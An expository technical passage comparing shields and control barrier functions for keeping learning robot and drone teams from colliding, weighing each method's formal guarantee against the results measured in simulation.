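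A proof is another source of confidence, and probably the best, because it directly addresses whether faults are absent. Littlewood and Strigini gave two reasons in 1993 not to trust a proof completely. It may contain an error, and it covers only a model of the system and its surroundings. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses are often wrong when they declare accidents as improbable as regulators require. An assessor could allow for this by asking how often engineers have proved a property that later turned out to be false, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting that information. Such information can greatly affect how much testing is needed. If a proof justifies 99.9 per cent confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, the number of clean trials required falls from 40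 million to about 370,000.

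## Robots on a grid: collision penalties compared with a shield

In 2021 ElSayed-Aly and colleagues published what they describe as the first safety guarantee for agents that learn together. Their method uses a shield, which checks every joint action and replaces the dangerous ones. Alshiekh and colleagues had introduced shields for a single learning agent three years earlier. The guarantee covers training as well as the finished policies, so it holds even while the agents are trying actions at random. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

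### A rule for a corridor

The worked example is a corridor of six cells in a row. A blue robot stands in cell 3 and an orange robot in cell 4. At each step, each robot moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. It earns 10 points for reaching either end of the corridor and loses 1 point for a collision. This penalty cannot prevent the first collisions, because the robots learn about it only by colliding a few times.

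The shield starts from a written rule instead. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds words about time, such as "always" (□) and "eventually", to the "and", "or" and "not" (¬) of ordinary logic. The simplest safety rule is □¬unsafe, which means that an unsafe state never occurs. A run that breaks this kind of rule does so at a definite step, which a program can watch for. A shield that enforces only safety rules does not guarantee liveness, so the robots may never deliver anything.

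For the corridor, let d be the number of blue's cell minus the number of orange's, so that d = −1 at the start. The rule is

□¬[ d = 0 ∨ (d = −1 ∧ ((stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay))) ∨ (d = 1 ∧ ((stay, right) ∨ (left, right) ∨ (left, stay))) ],

where each pair gives blue's action first and orange's second. The robots must never be in the same cell, and when they are neighbours they must not choose actions that drive one into the other. The pair (right, left) needs a mention of its own. Two neighbours that swapped cells would never share a cell at the end of a step, although they would have met head-on.

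### A game against the environment

The shield also needs a model of how actions change the situation. The corridor model tracks only the distance d and how each joint action affects it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues argue that a coarse model is often enough. Before a search and rescue mission, for example, engineers might have only low-resolution satellite images of the terrain. They could build a shield from those images but could not plan the robots' routes in detail, so the robots would still have to learn.

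A program combines the rule and the model into a two-player game between the environment and the robots. In each round, the environment chooses what the robots observe, and the robots then choose a joint action. The robots lose if an unsafe state ever occurs. The environment may make any move the model permits, however unlikely, so the result depends only on which events are possible.

The program then computes the winning region, the set of states from which the robots can stay safe indefinitely. This is the model's controlled invariant set. The usual method starts by listing every state that is not itself unsafe. It then removes each state from which no joint action is certain to lead to a state still on the list, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

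In the six-cell corridor, the program has few states to strike out, because both robots can always stay where they are. It would have more if a robot needed two cells to stop, so that choosing "right" moved it two cells over two steps. Suppose blue is in cell 1 and orange is in cell 5, and both set off towards each other. After one step they are in cells 2 and 4 and have not collided, but the next step takes both into cell 3. The program would strike out the state with moving robots in cells 2 and 4, and the shield would then stop the robots from setting off at the same time.

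While the robots run, the shield looks up the state their chosen joint action would lead to. If that state is in the winning region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield substitutes a joint action that stays in the winning region and changes as few robots' actions as possible. If blue chooses to stay in cell 3 and orange chooses to move left from cell 4, the shield leaves blue's action unchanged and makes orange stay in cell 4. Orange also loses a point, which helps it learn to avoid that choice.

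Favoring fewer changes can have odd results. Suppose blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4 drive at each other. Stopping only one of them still causes a collision, and stopping both changes two actions. Sending blue back to cell 2 while orange advances to cell 3 changes only blue's action, so the shield should choose that, or its mirror image, over a standstill.

Safety follows by the induction described earlier. Every joint action the shield outputs leads to a state in the winning region, and every state in that region has at least one joint action that stays within it. The proof does not depend on how the robots learn, because the shield acts only on their chosen actions. It does require the shield to receive both robots' choices before either moves.

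### Raising the penalty

The usual way to discourage robots from colliding is to raise the penalty until collisions become negligible. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried this on four grid maps, each with two robots that had to get from a start to a target. Each robot gained 100 points for reaching its target, and lost 1 point per move and 10 for hitting a wall. The researchers varied the penalty for hitting the other robot.

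The first experiments used independent Q-learning, in which each robot estimates the future reward of each action and ignores the other robot. Raising the collision penalty did not guarantee a test without collisions, and it made the robots slower. On two maps, MIT and SUNY, the robots learned to give up their targets to avoid the penalty. CQ-learning, in which a robot ignores the other except in places where the two have come into conflict, worked better. Collisions fell quickly at a fairly low penalty but did not stop.

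In the main comparison, the penalty was 30 points. The robots trained for 1,000 episodes, then ran ten test episodes. The experiment was repeated ten times with fresh robots. The table gives the average number of collisions, followed by the average number of steps the robots took.

| Map (fewest possible steps) | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ-learning with one central shield |
|---|---|---|---|
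| ISR (5) | 20.3 collisions, 30.4 steps | 0.4 collisions, 8.7 steps | 0 collisions, 7.0 steps |
| Pentagon (10) | 11.6 collisions, 46.6 steps | 0.2 collisions, 11.0 steps | 0 collisions, 12.1 steps |
| MIT (18) | 0 collisions, 20.8 steps | 0.9 collisions, 42.9 steps | 0 collisions, 28.4 steps |
| SUNY (10) | 72.6 collisions, 34.8 steps | 0.3 collisions, 14.0 steps | 0 collisions, 12.0 steps |

On the MIT map, independent Q-learning had no collisions either, and its robots were faster than those with a shield. But this count comes from 100 test episodes, so by the 3/n bound it is compatible with collisions in up to 3 per cent of episodes. The same algorithm collided often on the other three maps, and nothing in the MIT result explains why it should be safe on that one. The proof explains why the shielded robots don't collide. Their zero counts are still useful because they support two assumptions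 behind the proof, that the model matches the simulator and that the code works as intended.

During the tests, the robots still chose a random action 5 per cent of the time. The shield checks these moves like any others, but without a shield they may have caused some of the collisions, so the figures could overstate how dangerous the learned policies were.

On three of the four maps, CQ-learning with a shield took fewer steps and earned more reward than CQ-learning without one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that unsafe actions can destabilise learning and that removing them helps.

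Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found the same weakness in penalties on a three-by-three grid. Two robots trained with a collision penalty collided less often as training went on, and their collision rate fell faster than that of robots trained without a penalty, but it did not reach zero. The penalty also made them slightly less likely to reach their targets. Robots with a shield never collided. Those with the less restrictive of two shields were the most successful, and it made little difference whether they had trained with it or received it afterwards.

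### Collisions during training

A policy that never collides once trained may have caused many collisions during training. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues counted training collisions in a different simulation, in which four agents crossed an open area to reach their targets. The agents learned with MADDPG, an algorithm based on centralized training for decentralized execution. Over 20,000 training episodes without shields, they had about 207 collisions in a test called Cross and about 14,419 in one called Antipodal, compared with none in either test when they had shields.

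That is about one collision per hundred episodes in Cross and nearly three for every four episodes in Antipodal. Even 207 collisions could destroy real robots before they learned anything useful.

The agents lost 1 point for each collision. Higher penalties were not tested in this setting, so a better choice of penalty might have reduced the collision totals. In Antipodal, the agents earned more reward without shields than with them.

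### Dividing the map

A central shield has to account for every joint state and joint action in its model. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, four have 625, and the number of joint states grows in the same way. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed every shield they used in under two minutes on an ordinary computer, but they could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on these maps.

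The tests with four agents used factored shields, which divide the area among several smaller shields, each responsible for the robots in its part. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. Orange could then move from cell 4 to cell 3 only if the right-hand shield let it leave and the left-hand shield let it enter. If blue is staying in cell 3, the left-hand shield blocks the move and orange stays in cell 4. Because a move can be blocked this way, the right-hand shield must keep any third robot out of cell 4 until orange has gone.

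This arrangement is still provably safe, because each robot always has at least one shield and two shields must approve any move across a border. But the robots took slightly more steps with factored shields than with a central one, needing 7.3 on the ISR map, 13.2 on Pentagon, 30.0 on MIT and 14.0 on SUNY. On the MIT map, their average reward also fell from about 74 to 38. The researchers had to draw the borders by hand, using blocks of three by three cells.

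Xiao, Lyu and Dolan explain why robots get stuck at borders in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Suppose blue is in cell 2 and orange in cell 3, and both want to move right. A central shield would let them move together. But the left-hand shield has no information on whether the right-hand shield will admit orange to cell 4, so it makes blue wait in case orange stays in cell 3.

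Xiao and colleagues instead let shields move with the robots. Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach in the next few steps. When robots come close together, their shields merge into one that covers them all, and when they separate, it splits again. Robots therefore no longer have to wait at the border. If all the robots gather in one place, however, the merged shield becomes a central shield and requires as much computation as one. Xiao and colleagues reduce this computation by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead.

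### Safe joint actions that separate shields lose

Many robot teams have no central computer that can check every robot's choice before any of them moves. Each robot then needs its own shield, based on what that robot can observe. These separate shields can block some joint actions that are safe.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most from (1, 0). A central shield can permit all three safe joint actions. But if each agent has its own shield, which permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent can ever choose 1, because the other might choose 1 too. The agents can then only play (0, 0), even though (1, 0) is also safe and earns more.

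Adalat and colleagues recover it by adding a commitment. If agent 2's shield makes it always choose 0, then agent 1's shield can safely permit both 0 and 1, and the agents can play (1, 0) without communicating. They call a set of commitments, one for each agent, a contract.

They compare this with two earlier methods for separate shields. In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis proposed starting from one joint action known to be safe and adding actions to each agent's list of permitted actions, as long as every combination of listed actions remains safe. In the example, the method could start from (0, 0) and add 1 to agent 1's list. It could not then add 1 to agent 2's list. If it started with agent 2 instead, it would keep (0, 1) and lose the more rewarding (1, 0). Two independent lists cannot permit all three safe joint actions, because lists that both contain 1 also permit (1, 1), which is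 unsafe.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) put the agents in order and let each rely on guarantees from those before it. For example, if agent 2 comes first and guarantees that it will choose 0, agent 1 can assume that it will. The agents can also train in the same order, so that each learns alongside the already trained policies of those before it.

Ordering the commitments does not help when they depend on each other. Suppose robot A can keep a passing bay free only if robot B does not block the aisle, and B can keep the aisle clear only if the bay is free. Neither guarantee can come first, so Adalat and colleagues check the whole contract at once. The commitments together must imply the overall safety rule, and each agent must have a list of actions such that every combination of listed actions keeps all the commitments. The same must hold in every state those actions lead to. The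 argument is not circular, because the commitments hold at the start and each step preserves them for the next.

In one of the simulated tasks, Pressure Plate, two agents each hold a door open by standing on a plate while a third runs through both doors. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A separate shield for the runner has to account for the possibility that another agent steps off its plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If the other two agents' shields stop them from leaving their plates early, the runner can go through.

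In another task, set in a simulated warehouse, an empty robot must make way for one carrying a requested shelf. Separate shields cannot enforce this rule without commitments, because the two robots must sometimes make matching moves in the same step. The same was true of the rules for Pressure Plate and a routing task, so three of the six tasks had no factored shield for the full rule. On the other three, agents with contracts received more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields and came close to the reward of a centrally controlled team. Some of the rules concern deadlocks or failed attempts to pick up food, so the results are evidence about enforcing rules in general and only partly about collisions.

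The program searches for contracts that pass a safety check. For a line of cars, it searched through 12,001 candidates, the most for any task, and only 22 passed. During training, the agents try out the approved contracts and keep the ones that earn the most reward. This trial and error carries no risk within the model, because every approved contract is safe. The agents can learn the best safe policy only if one of those contracts permits it.

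### Robots with a limited view

Each robot must also be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes. Yang and Yoshida studied robots that cannot communicate and see only the cells around them. Their shields track the situations a robot might be in, given what it has seen so far, and permit only actions that are safe in all of them.

Two robots moved at random on a four-by-four grid with obstacles in nine of its cells. Without a shield, they collided in 73 per cent of runs. The less restrictive shield, whose results are in the table, prevented every collision.

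| Robots and range of view | Collisions without a shield | All targets reached with the shield | Shield ran out of safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, one cell | 72.7% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Two robots, no view | 72.7% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| Three robots, two cells | 96.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| Three robots, one cell | 96.9% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

The last column shows that a safety guarantee can fail without a collision. In those runs, the shield reached a point where it could not find any action that was certain to be safe. Yang and Yoshida count this separately from a collision, but a real robot would need a backup controller to decide what to do next. Their more cautious shield always found a safe action, largely by keeping the robots where they were. With two robots that could see one cell, both reached their targets in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

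The experiment also depends on what counts as a collision. For simplicity, Yang and Yoshida forbid robots only from ending a move in the same cell. Two neighbouring robots may therefore swap cells, even though physical robots could crash head-on doing so. The rule for the six-cell corridor explicitly forbids such swaps.

### When the model is wrong

A shield with a correct rule can still allow a collision if its model gives the wrong result for an action. Suppose blue is in cell 1, at the left end of the corridor, orange is in cell 2, and both choose "left". A model that tracked only the distance between them and assumed that every move succeeds would show them still one cell apart, so the shield would allow the action. In the real corridor, the wall stops blue and orange drives into blue. Engineers who think of this case can add the walls to the model, but nothing in the proof shows that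 the walls are missing.

The shield also assumes that every robot obeys it. If a person drives a forklift into the corridor, the forklift is part of the environment, and the robots must be able to stay safe whatever it does. The winning region then shrinks, and in a narrow corridor it may be empty.

Random faults cause a similar problem. A classical shield is meant to rule out unsafe states completely, so it treats a one-in-a-million event like any other. If a wheel can always slip far enough to cause a crash, there is no winning region. Engineers may then limit the probability of an unsafe state instead, but this makes shields much harder to design.

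In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that a common type of probabilistic shield does not guarantee any such limit. This shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks those that raise the risk by more than a set factor. Two risky actions in a row can each pass this test but together exceed the limit.

They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can enforce the limit without interfering with at least one policy that already meets it. For example, a robot might enter aisle A or aisle B with equal probability, with the probability of a crash limited to 50 per cent. In each aisle, driving fast always causes a crash and driving slowly never does. A policy of driving fast in only one aisle therefore meets the limit, but a policy of driving fast in both always leads to a crash. When the robot is in one aisle, the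 shield has no information about what the policy would do in the other. Permitting fast driving in both aisles lets through the policy that always crashes, while forbidding it in either aisle interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

One way around this is to make the robot specify in advance where it will take risks. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the robot a risk budget, which it divides among the situations that might come next. In the example, the robot could assign all its risk to aisle A and none to aisle B, and the shield would then make it drive slowly in B. With this information, the shield can permit policies that a standard shield would have to block.

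### Learning the model from data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also cover the case where the probabilities are unknown. They try each action many times in a simulator and compute a range for the probability of each result. For example, if a robot slips in 10 out of 1,000 moves, a standard 95 per cent range for its chance of slipping is about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The shield uses the worst combination of values within these ranges.

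The guarantee then has two parts. With a stated confidence, such as 95 per cent, all the ranges contain the true values. If they do, the probability of breaking the rule is at most a chosen limit, say 1 per cent. Adding the two risks gives a combined figure of about 6 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence in 1,000 ranges at once, the method needs 99.995 per cent confidence in each, which requires wider ranges or more data.

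In tests on variants of three simulated tasks, shields that used the single most likely value for each probability often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce. Shields that used a range for each probability met it, but until more data were available, they restricted the agent more and the agent earned less reward. With very few samples, it was sometimes impossible to construct such a shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the tests support the proof but add little evidence of their own.

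No amount of sampling can show that an event is impossible. A robot that hasn't skidded in 20,000 moves may still skid on the next one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineers know which events can happen or that every possible event has at least a certain probability. The second assumption lets them conclude, after enough samples, that they have probably seen every possible event, but it is hard to justify for rare faults, which are often the dangerous ones.

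A physical robot can crash while it is collecting the data needed to learn how likely crashes are. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore update the shield as data come in during training. They assume that the engineers know which events are possible but not how likely they are. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the robot may never collect the data that would show the action to be safe. An optimistic shield permits the action, even though the true risk may be as high as 30 per cent.

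Their shield also gives a weaker guarantee than a limit on risk for the whole run. It calculates risk over a fixed number of steps ahead and doesn't count the risks the robot has already taken. If no action meets the limit, it permits those whose risk is close to the lowest available.

These three studies of probabilistic shields each cover a single agent, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave the extension to games with several players for future work. The amount of data needed would alone make that extension a large step. Two robots in the six-cell corridor have 36 joint states and nine joint actions, or 324 combinations. Sampling each combination 20,000 times, the largest number that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used, would take about 6.5 million moves. Four robots would need about 2.1 billion. Engineers could sample each robot separately if one robot's chance of slipping did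 not depend on the others, but the guarantee would then also depend on that assumption, which would be false if the robots ever pushed against each other.

Xiao and colleagues train a neural network to predict the results of several agents' actions, and compute their merging shields from its predictions. They say the resulting guarantee holds with high probability. But they collect the training data using random actions, before there is a model from which to compute a shield. With physical robots, this first phase would carry the risk that the shield is meant to remove.

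## Robot and drone teams kept apart by barrier functions

Large numbers of robots already work close together, including warehouse fleets that carry shelves and crates, factory arms within reach of one another, and drones that fly in groups. A collision can be serious even with nobody nearby. In July 2021, a fire broke out at Ocado's grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and the company said that three robots had collided on the grid where they travel. Ocado did not blame learned control, so the fire illustrates the hazard of collisions but is not evidence about how safe learned policies are.

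Some of these fleets use machine learning, but mostly in forms other than multi-agent reinforcement learning. Amazon, which had about a million warehouse robots in July 2025, announced its DeepFleet model that month and said it would cut the robots' travel times by 10 per cent. According to the company's technical paper, DeepFleet's networks learn from recordings of robot movements, not by trial and error. Krnjaic and colleagues trained several agents together in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022), but only in simulation, and the agents learned where to go next to collect orders, not how to steer. RoboBallet, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind and partners, plans the movements of up to eight robot arms in a shared workspace. It was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, but a single network commands all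 the arms, so it is closer to one central agent than to a team.

Researchers have flown small drones in laboratories using jointly trained policies that steer robots away from each other. Many of these policies rely on barrier functions.

### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A shield works through a list of joint states, which suits a grid. On an open floor, positions and speeds vary continuously, so no such list exists. A barrier function replaces it with a formula: a function h of the joint state that is zero or more where the system is safe and negative where it is not. For two robots that must stay at least 1 metre apart, the simplest choice is

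h = d − 1,

where d is the distance between them in metres. To keep h from becoming negative, engineers limit how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. While h is large, the robots may approach each other quickly. The limit tightens as h shrinks, and at h = 0 they may not approach at all. If they always approach as fast as the limit allows, h follows the curve h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value. This curve gets closer to zero but never reaches it. If they approach more slowly, h stays above the curve.

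Suppose the robots are 3 metres apart and α is 1 per second. Then h is 2, and they may close at up to 2 metres per second. The limit falls to 1 metre per second when they are 2 metres apart, and to 0.1 metres per second when they are 1.1 metres apart. If they start 3 metres apart and always close at the limit, they are still 1.1 metres apart after three seconds.

The learned policies can propose any speeds they like, and a safety filter then picks the permitted speeds closest to the proposal. Suppose robot A's policy proposes 2 metres per second towards B, and B's proposes 1 metre per second towards A. They would close at 3 metres per second, which is too fast. The filter looks for speeds a and b that minimise

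(a − 2)² + (b − 1)², subject to a + b ≤ 2.

The solution slows each robot by half a metre per second, so A drives at 1.5 and B at 0.5. When the actions affect dh/dt linearly, as they do here, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve many times a second.

To share the limit this way, each robot needs to know what the other has proposed. A fixed split avoids this exchange by giving each robot half the allowance, which is 1 metre per second at a distance of 3 metres. But A then has to move slowly past a parked robot, even though that robot isn't using its half.

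### When the other robot does not cooperate

Keeping to its half of the allowance does not protect A if B ignores the limit and keeps driving at 2 metres per second. If A still uses its own half, the gap falls below 1 metre after about 0.8 seconds.

A can respond by doing all of the avoidance itself. It must keep its speed below h − 2, which means standing still when the gap is 3 metres, reversing at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres, and at almost 2 metres per second as it approaches 1 metre. This works if A can reverse that fast and has clear floor behind it, but if a shelf is in the way, A has no safe action left.

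*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) defines two filters. The cooperative filter adjusts both robots' actions together, while the non-cooperative filter is designed for the worst thing the other robot can do. Using the non-cooperative filter everywhere would avoid the need for trust, but a robot would have to back away from any neighbour within 3 metres that could drive at it at 2 metres per second, and robots in a busy warehouse would barely move. The cooperative filter's guarantee, like a shield's, does not cover a forklift driver or a broken controller unless the engineers treat these as non-cooperative and accept the loss of speed.

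### Robots that take time to stop

The rule above assumes that robots can change speed instantly. With α at 3 per second, it would let two robots 3 metres apart close at 6 metres per second. If each can brake at 2 metres per second squared, they would close another 4.5 metres before stopping, but they have only 2 metres left before they reach the minimum distance. They would therefore come too close, even though they had obeyed the rule until they could no longer brake hard enough to follow it. A valid barrier function has to take speed and braking into account.

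One way to do this is to apply the condition twice. The first step defines ζ = dh/dt + α₁h, which is negative when the robots are closing too fast for their distance. The second step requires dζ/dt ≥ −α₂ζ. Because dζ/dt depends on acceleration, this requirement limits what the motors and brakes do. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses this higher-order version for simulated cars.

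With both constants at 1 per second and the robots 3 metres apart, a pair closing at half a metre per second may speed up by at most 1 metre per second squared. A pair closing at 1 metre per second may not speed up, and a pair closing at 1.5 metres per second must be slowing by at least 1 metre per second squared. Engineers still have to check that the formula never requires more braking than the robots can deliver. *GCBF+*, a 2024 paper on learned barrier functions, describes finding a barrier function that respects such limits as a complex problem.

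### Learning the barrier function

For robots that steer, tilt or carry momentum among many neighbours, a suitable h is hard to write by hand. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained one neural network to act as h and another as the policy, at the same time. Each agent's h depends only on its own state and on the neighbours it can observe. Qin and colleagues prove that the whole team stays safe if every agent's h meets three conditions:

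- h is at least zero in every permitted starting state.
- h is negative in every dangerous state.
- wherever h is at least zero, the policy's action satisfies dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

The training program turns these conditions into penalties. It runs the agents together in a simulator, samples states from the run, and adjusts both networks to reduce the violations it finds. It then runs the updated policy to collect new states and repeats the process. Another penalty keeps each action close to that of a conventional controller that heads for the goal.

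Qin and colleagues train several agents together and give the training program a model of how the agents move. The program can then calculate directly how a change in the policy network affects the violations, without inferring this from rewards, so the method isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Training therefore takes fewer samples, and the two model-free reinforcement learning methods in their comparison needed a thousand times as many.

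Qin and colleagues trained with eight agents and tested with up to 1,024, all in simulation, by giving the extra agents copies of the trained networks. With 32 agents, their method stayed safer than the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. Their safety rate is the share of time that agents spend outside the dangerous set, averaged over the team. This is a more lenient measure than the share of trips without a collision. A team could score 99 per cent even if every agent spent ten steps of a 1,000-step run too close to something. Qin and colleagues say they cannot guarantee complete safety, because the barrier conditions may fail in states that the training program never sampled.

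### One function for a team of any size

The proof by Qin and colleagues leaves a problem when neighbours enter or leave sensor range. If a robot's arrival makes h jump from 2 to −1, a limit on how fast h falls does not help. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a graph control barrier function, in which a neighbour's influence fades smoothly to zero at the edge of sensor range. A robot that enters range therefore changes h gradually.

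A single barrier function can provably certify a team of any size. Each robot's condition involves only a limited number of nearby robots, because only so many fit within sensor range without colliding. The condition is therefore the same on a floor with eight robots as on one with a thousand. The proof assumes that every robot's condition holds at all times, and that sensors reach far enough for a safe action to exist once an obstacle comes into view.

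Training starts from a conventional controller that steers toward the goal. A quadratic program finds the actions closest to the controller's that satisfy the current barrier function, and the policy network learns to imitate them. The quadratic program requires information about the whole team, but the trained network needs only local information. As in Qin and colleagues' work, several agents learn together from a model of their motion rather than by reinforcement.

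Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a swarm of small Crazyflie drones, which swapped positions in a crowded space and docked on a moving target. In simulation, they trained with eight agents and tested with more than a thousand. In crowded two-dimensional settings, the success rate was over 95 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for their previous version. For agents with more complicated motion, such as realistic drones, it was over 55 per cent, compared with less than 10. Because these are success rates, some of the failures may be agents that never arrived rather than agents that collided.

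### From the proof to the trained network

Success rates of 55 or even 95 per cent do not contradict a theorem that covers a thousand robots, because the theorem assumes that h is a barrier function, and training does not establish that it is. Even a training loss of zero would show only that there were no violations in the sample.

Some of the gap comes from shortcuts in training. Zhang and colleagues' method labels a state as safe by simulating the current policy for a fixed number of steps and checking for collisions, so it misses a collision that would happen one step later. It estimates dh/dt from the change in h between two successive moments. When the quadratic program has no solution, the method relaxes the barrier condition and adds a penalty. The policy network also only approximates the quadratic program's solution, and a small error near the boundary can be enough to push an agent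 across it.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) first train a team by multi-agent reinforcement learning without safety constraints, freeze its policy, and then train a second network to add a correction to each action. They describe the result as achieving zero violations, but in their own simulated test, where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the violation rate was 3.3 per cent. The uncorrected policy had a rate of 31.2 per cent and reached only slightly more landmarks. MACPO, the constrained method that did so badly in the load-pushing test by Zheng and colleagues, had a lower violation rate of 2.3 per cent but covered the fewest landmarks. It is also unclear what the rate counts, because Deng and colleagues define it as one minus the share of landmarks reached, which would give 17 per cent for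 their method.

Ahmad and colleagues keep the barrier condition outside the network. In HMARL-CBF, the agents use reinforcement learning to jointly learn a high-level policy that chooses a skill for each simulated car: cruise, speed up, slow down, or change lanes left or right. A quadratic program then carries out the skill while enforcing hand-written barrier functions for nearby cars and road edges. Learning adjusts the program's settings, such as α and the size of the safety zone around each car, but cannot switch the constraints off, so the guarantee is meant to cover training as well as use.

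Between 93 and 99 per cent of cars succeeded in five road layouts, including merges, roundabouts and tollgates. The best of the other methods reached 48 per cent at the merge and 11 per cent at the tollgate. Ahmad and colleagues also tried higher safety penalties for these other methods at a bottleneck, but as in the grid experiments, this didn't reliably help. Multiplying the penalty by five raised one method's success rate from 9 to 58 per cent, but multiplying it by ten gave only 18 per cent.

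Failures include cars that ran out of time as well as those that crashed or left the road, so not every failure breaches the guarantee, though some probably do. When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 97 to 90 per cent, and some of the failed cars had hit the road boundary, which a barrier function was supposed to prevent. One possible reason is that the barrier functions use a simplified model of a car, while the simulator uses a fuller physics engine. Another is that the proof assumes the quadratic program always has a solution.

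| Work | Tested on | Claimed guarantee | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Up to 1,024 simulated agents | Team is safe if every agent meets the barrier conditions | Safer than other methods, but below 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 1,000 simulated agents; a small drone swarm | Any size of team is safe if the barrier function is valid | Success over 95% in crowded 2D tests, over 55% with complex motion |
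| Ahmad and colleagues | Up to 45 simulated cars | Safe during training and use | 93–99% of cars succeeded |
| Deng and colleagues | Simulated landmark task | Zero violations | 3.3% violation rate |

The guarantees in the table hold only under certain conditions, and nobody confirmed that the systems that produced the measured results met those conditions. For now, the evidence that these systems are safe comes from measurements, and the theorem gives a reason to expect good results.

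### Limits that conflict

A hand-written or exactly computed barrier function avoids the problem of unsampled states. But with three or more robots, the limits it imposes can become impossible to satisfy.

Suppose robots A and C face each other in an aisle, 5.5 metres apart, with B standing halfway between them. A and C are both driving towards B at 2 metres per second, and all three robots can speed up or brake at only 1 metre per second squared. The minimum distance is again 1 metre. A and C each need 2 metres to stop, which leaves 1.5 metres between them, so they are safe as a pair. A and B are also safe as a pair because B can move away towards C, and B and C are safe because B can move away towards A. But B cannot move both ways at once, and it needs 1 metre of space on each side in a gap that will be only 1.5 metres wide. The three robots are therefore certain to break the limit, even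 though every pair passes the test.

In some states, every pair of vehicles can stay safe but the whole team cannot. Control engineers call a region of such states a "leaky corner", because the states look safe when each pair is checked separately. Choi and colleagues give an example with three air taxis, small passenger aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air. The aircraft start in positions where each pair could avoid each other, but when all three take avoiding action, they still come too close.

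In principle, engineers could calculate the safe set for the whole team. Choi and colleagues did this for two air taxis, whose relative situation takes five numbers to describe, in less than an hour on one graphics processor. For each situation, they computed the smallest distance there would be between the two aircraft if both did their best to stay apart. Subtracting the required separation from this distance gives a barrier function that accounts for turning and braking limits. The computing time grows so fast with each added number that the calculation soon becomes impractical for larger groups.

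### Learning to avoid a crowd

Choi and colleagues therefore train the policy to avoid situations where limits might conflict instead, and a pairwise filter handles the rest.

They first prove a condition under which a robot can avoid conflicts. At most one neighbour may be so close that avoiding a collision would need both robots to cooperate, and all the others must be far enough away to keep clear whatever the robot does. The robot can then coordinate with its one close neighbour while the rest avoid it. To make the condition easier to use, they convert it into a conflict range. This range is 1 metre for their drones, which must stay half a metre apart, and 4,600 feet for air taxis, which must stay 2,200 feet apart.

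The finished system has three layers. A policy trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning steers each robot to its waypoints and is meant to keep it from having more than one neighbour within the conflict range. If several neighbours are within that range anyway, a second component picks the one with the lowest barrier value, which marks the most urgent conflict. A cooperative filter then adjusts the actions of the robot and that neighbour.

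During training, an agent loses reward for approaching others within the conflict range only when more than one is there, since the filter can handle a single neighbour. The filter is off for the first half of training because early restrictions tend to produce overcautious policies, so the agents can collide freely during that time. It is then turned on with a required distance of zero, which grows to its full value.

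The proof shows that one robot's limits need not conflict, but its neighbours' avoidance manoeuvres may still interfere with each other. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee covers only pairs and that the general case remains open.

Choi and colleagues compared the layered system in simulation with a standard hand-designed barrier function and with DG-PPO, which learns its barrier function during reinforcement learning. Each method was trained with four drones. In 25 test runs with four drones, all three methods had almost no near-collisions, in which two drones were closer than the required distance. In 25 runs with eight drones that had to cross between two lines, DG-PPO had near-collisions 9.1 per cent of the time and the hand-designed barrier 8.8 per cent, while the layered system had none. Choi and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of 100 per cent safety,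 but 25 runs without a near-collision are compatible with one occurring in up to 11 per cent of runs, and there is no proof of safety for eight drones.

In a harder test, Choi and colleagues simulated air taxis on busy routes around San Francisco Bay, with eight aircraft merging into one corridor or 16 crossing at an intersection. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The last column gives the share of recorded moments when a pair was closer than that.

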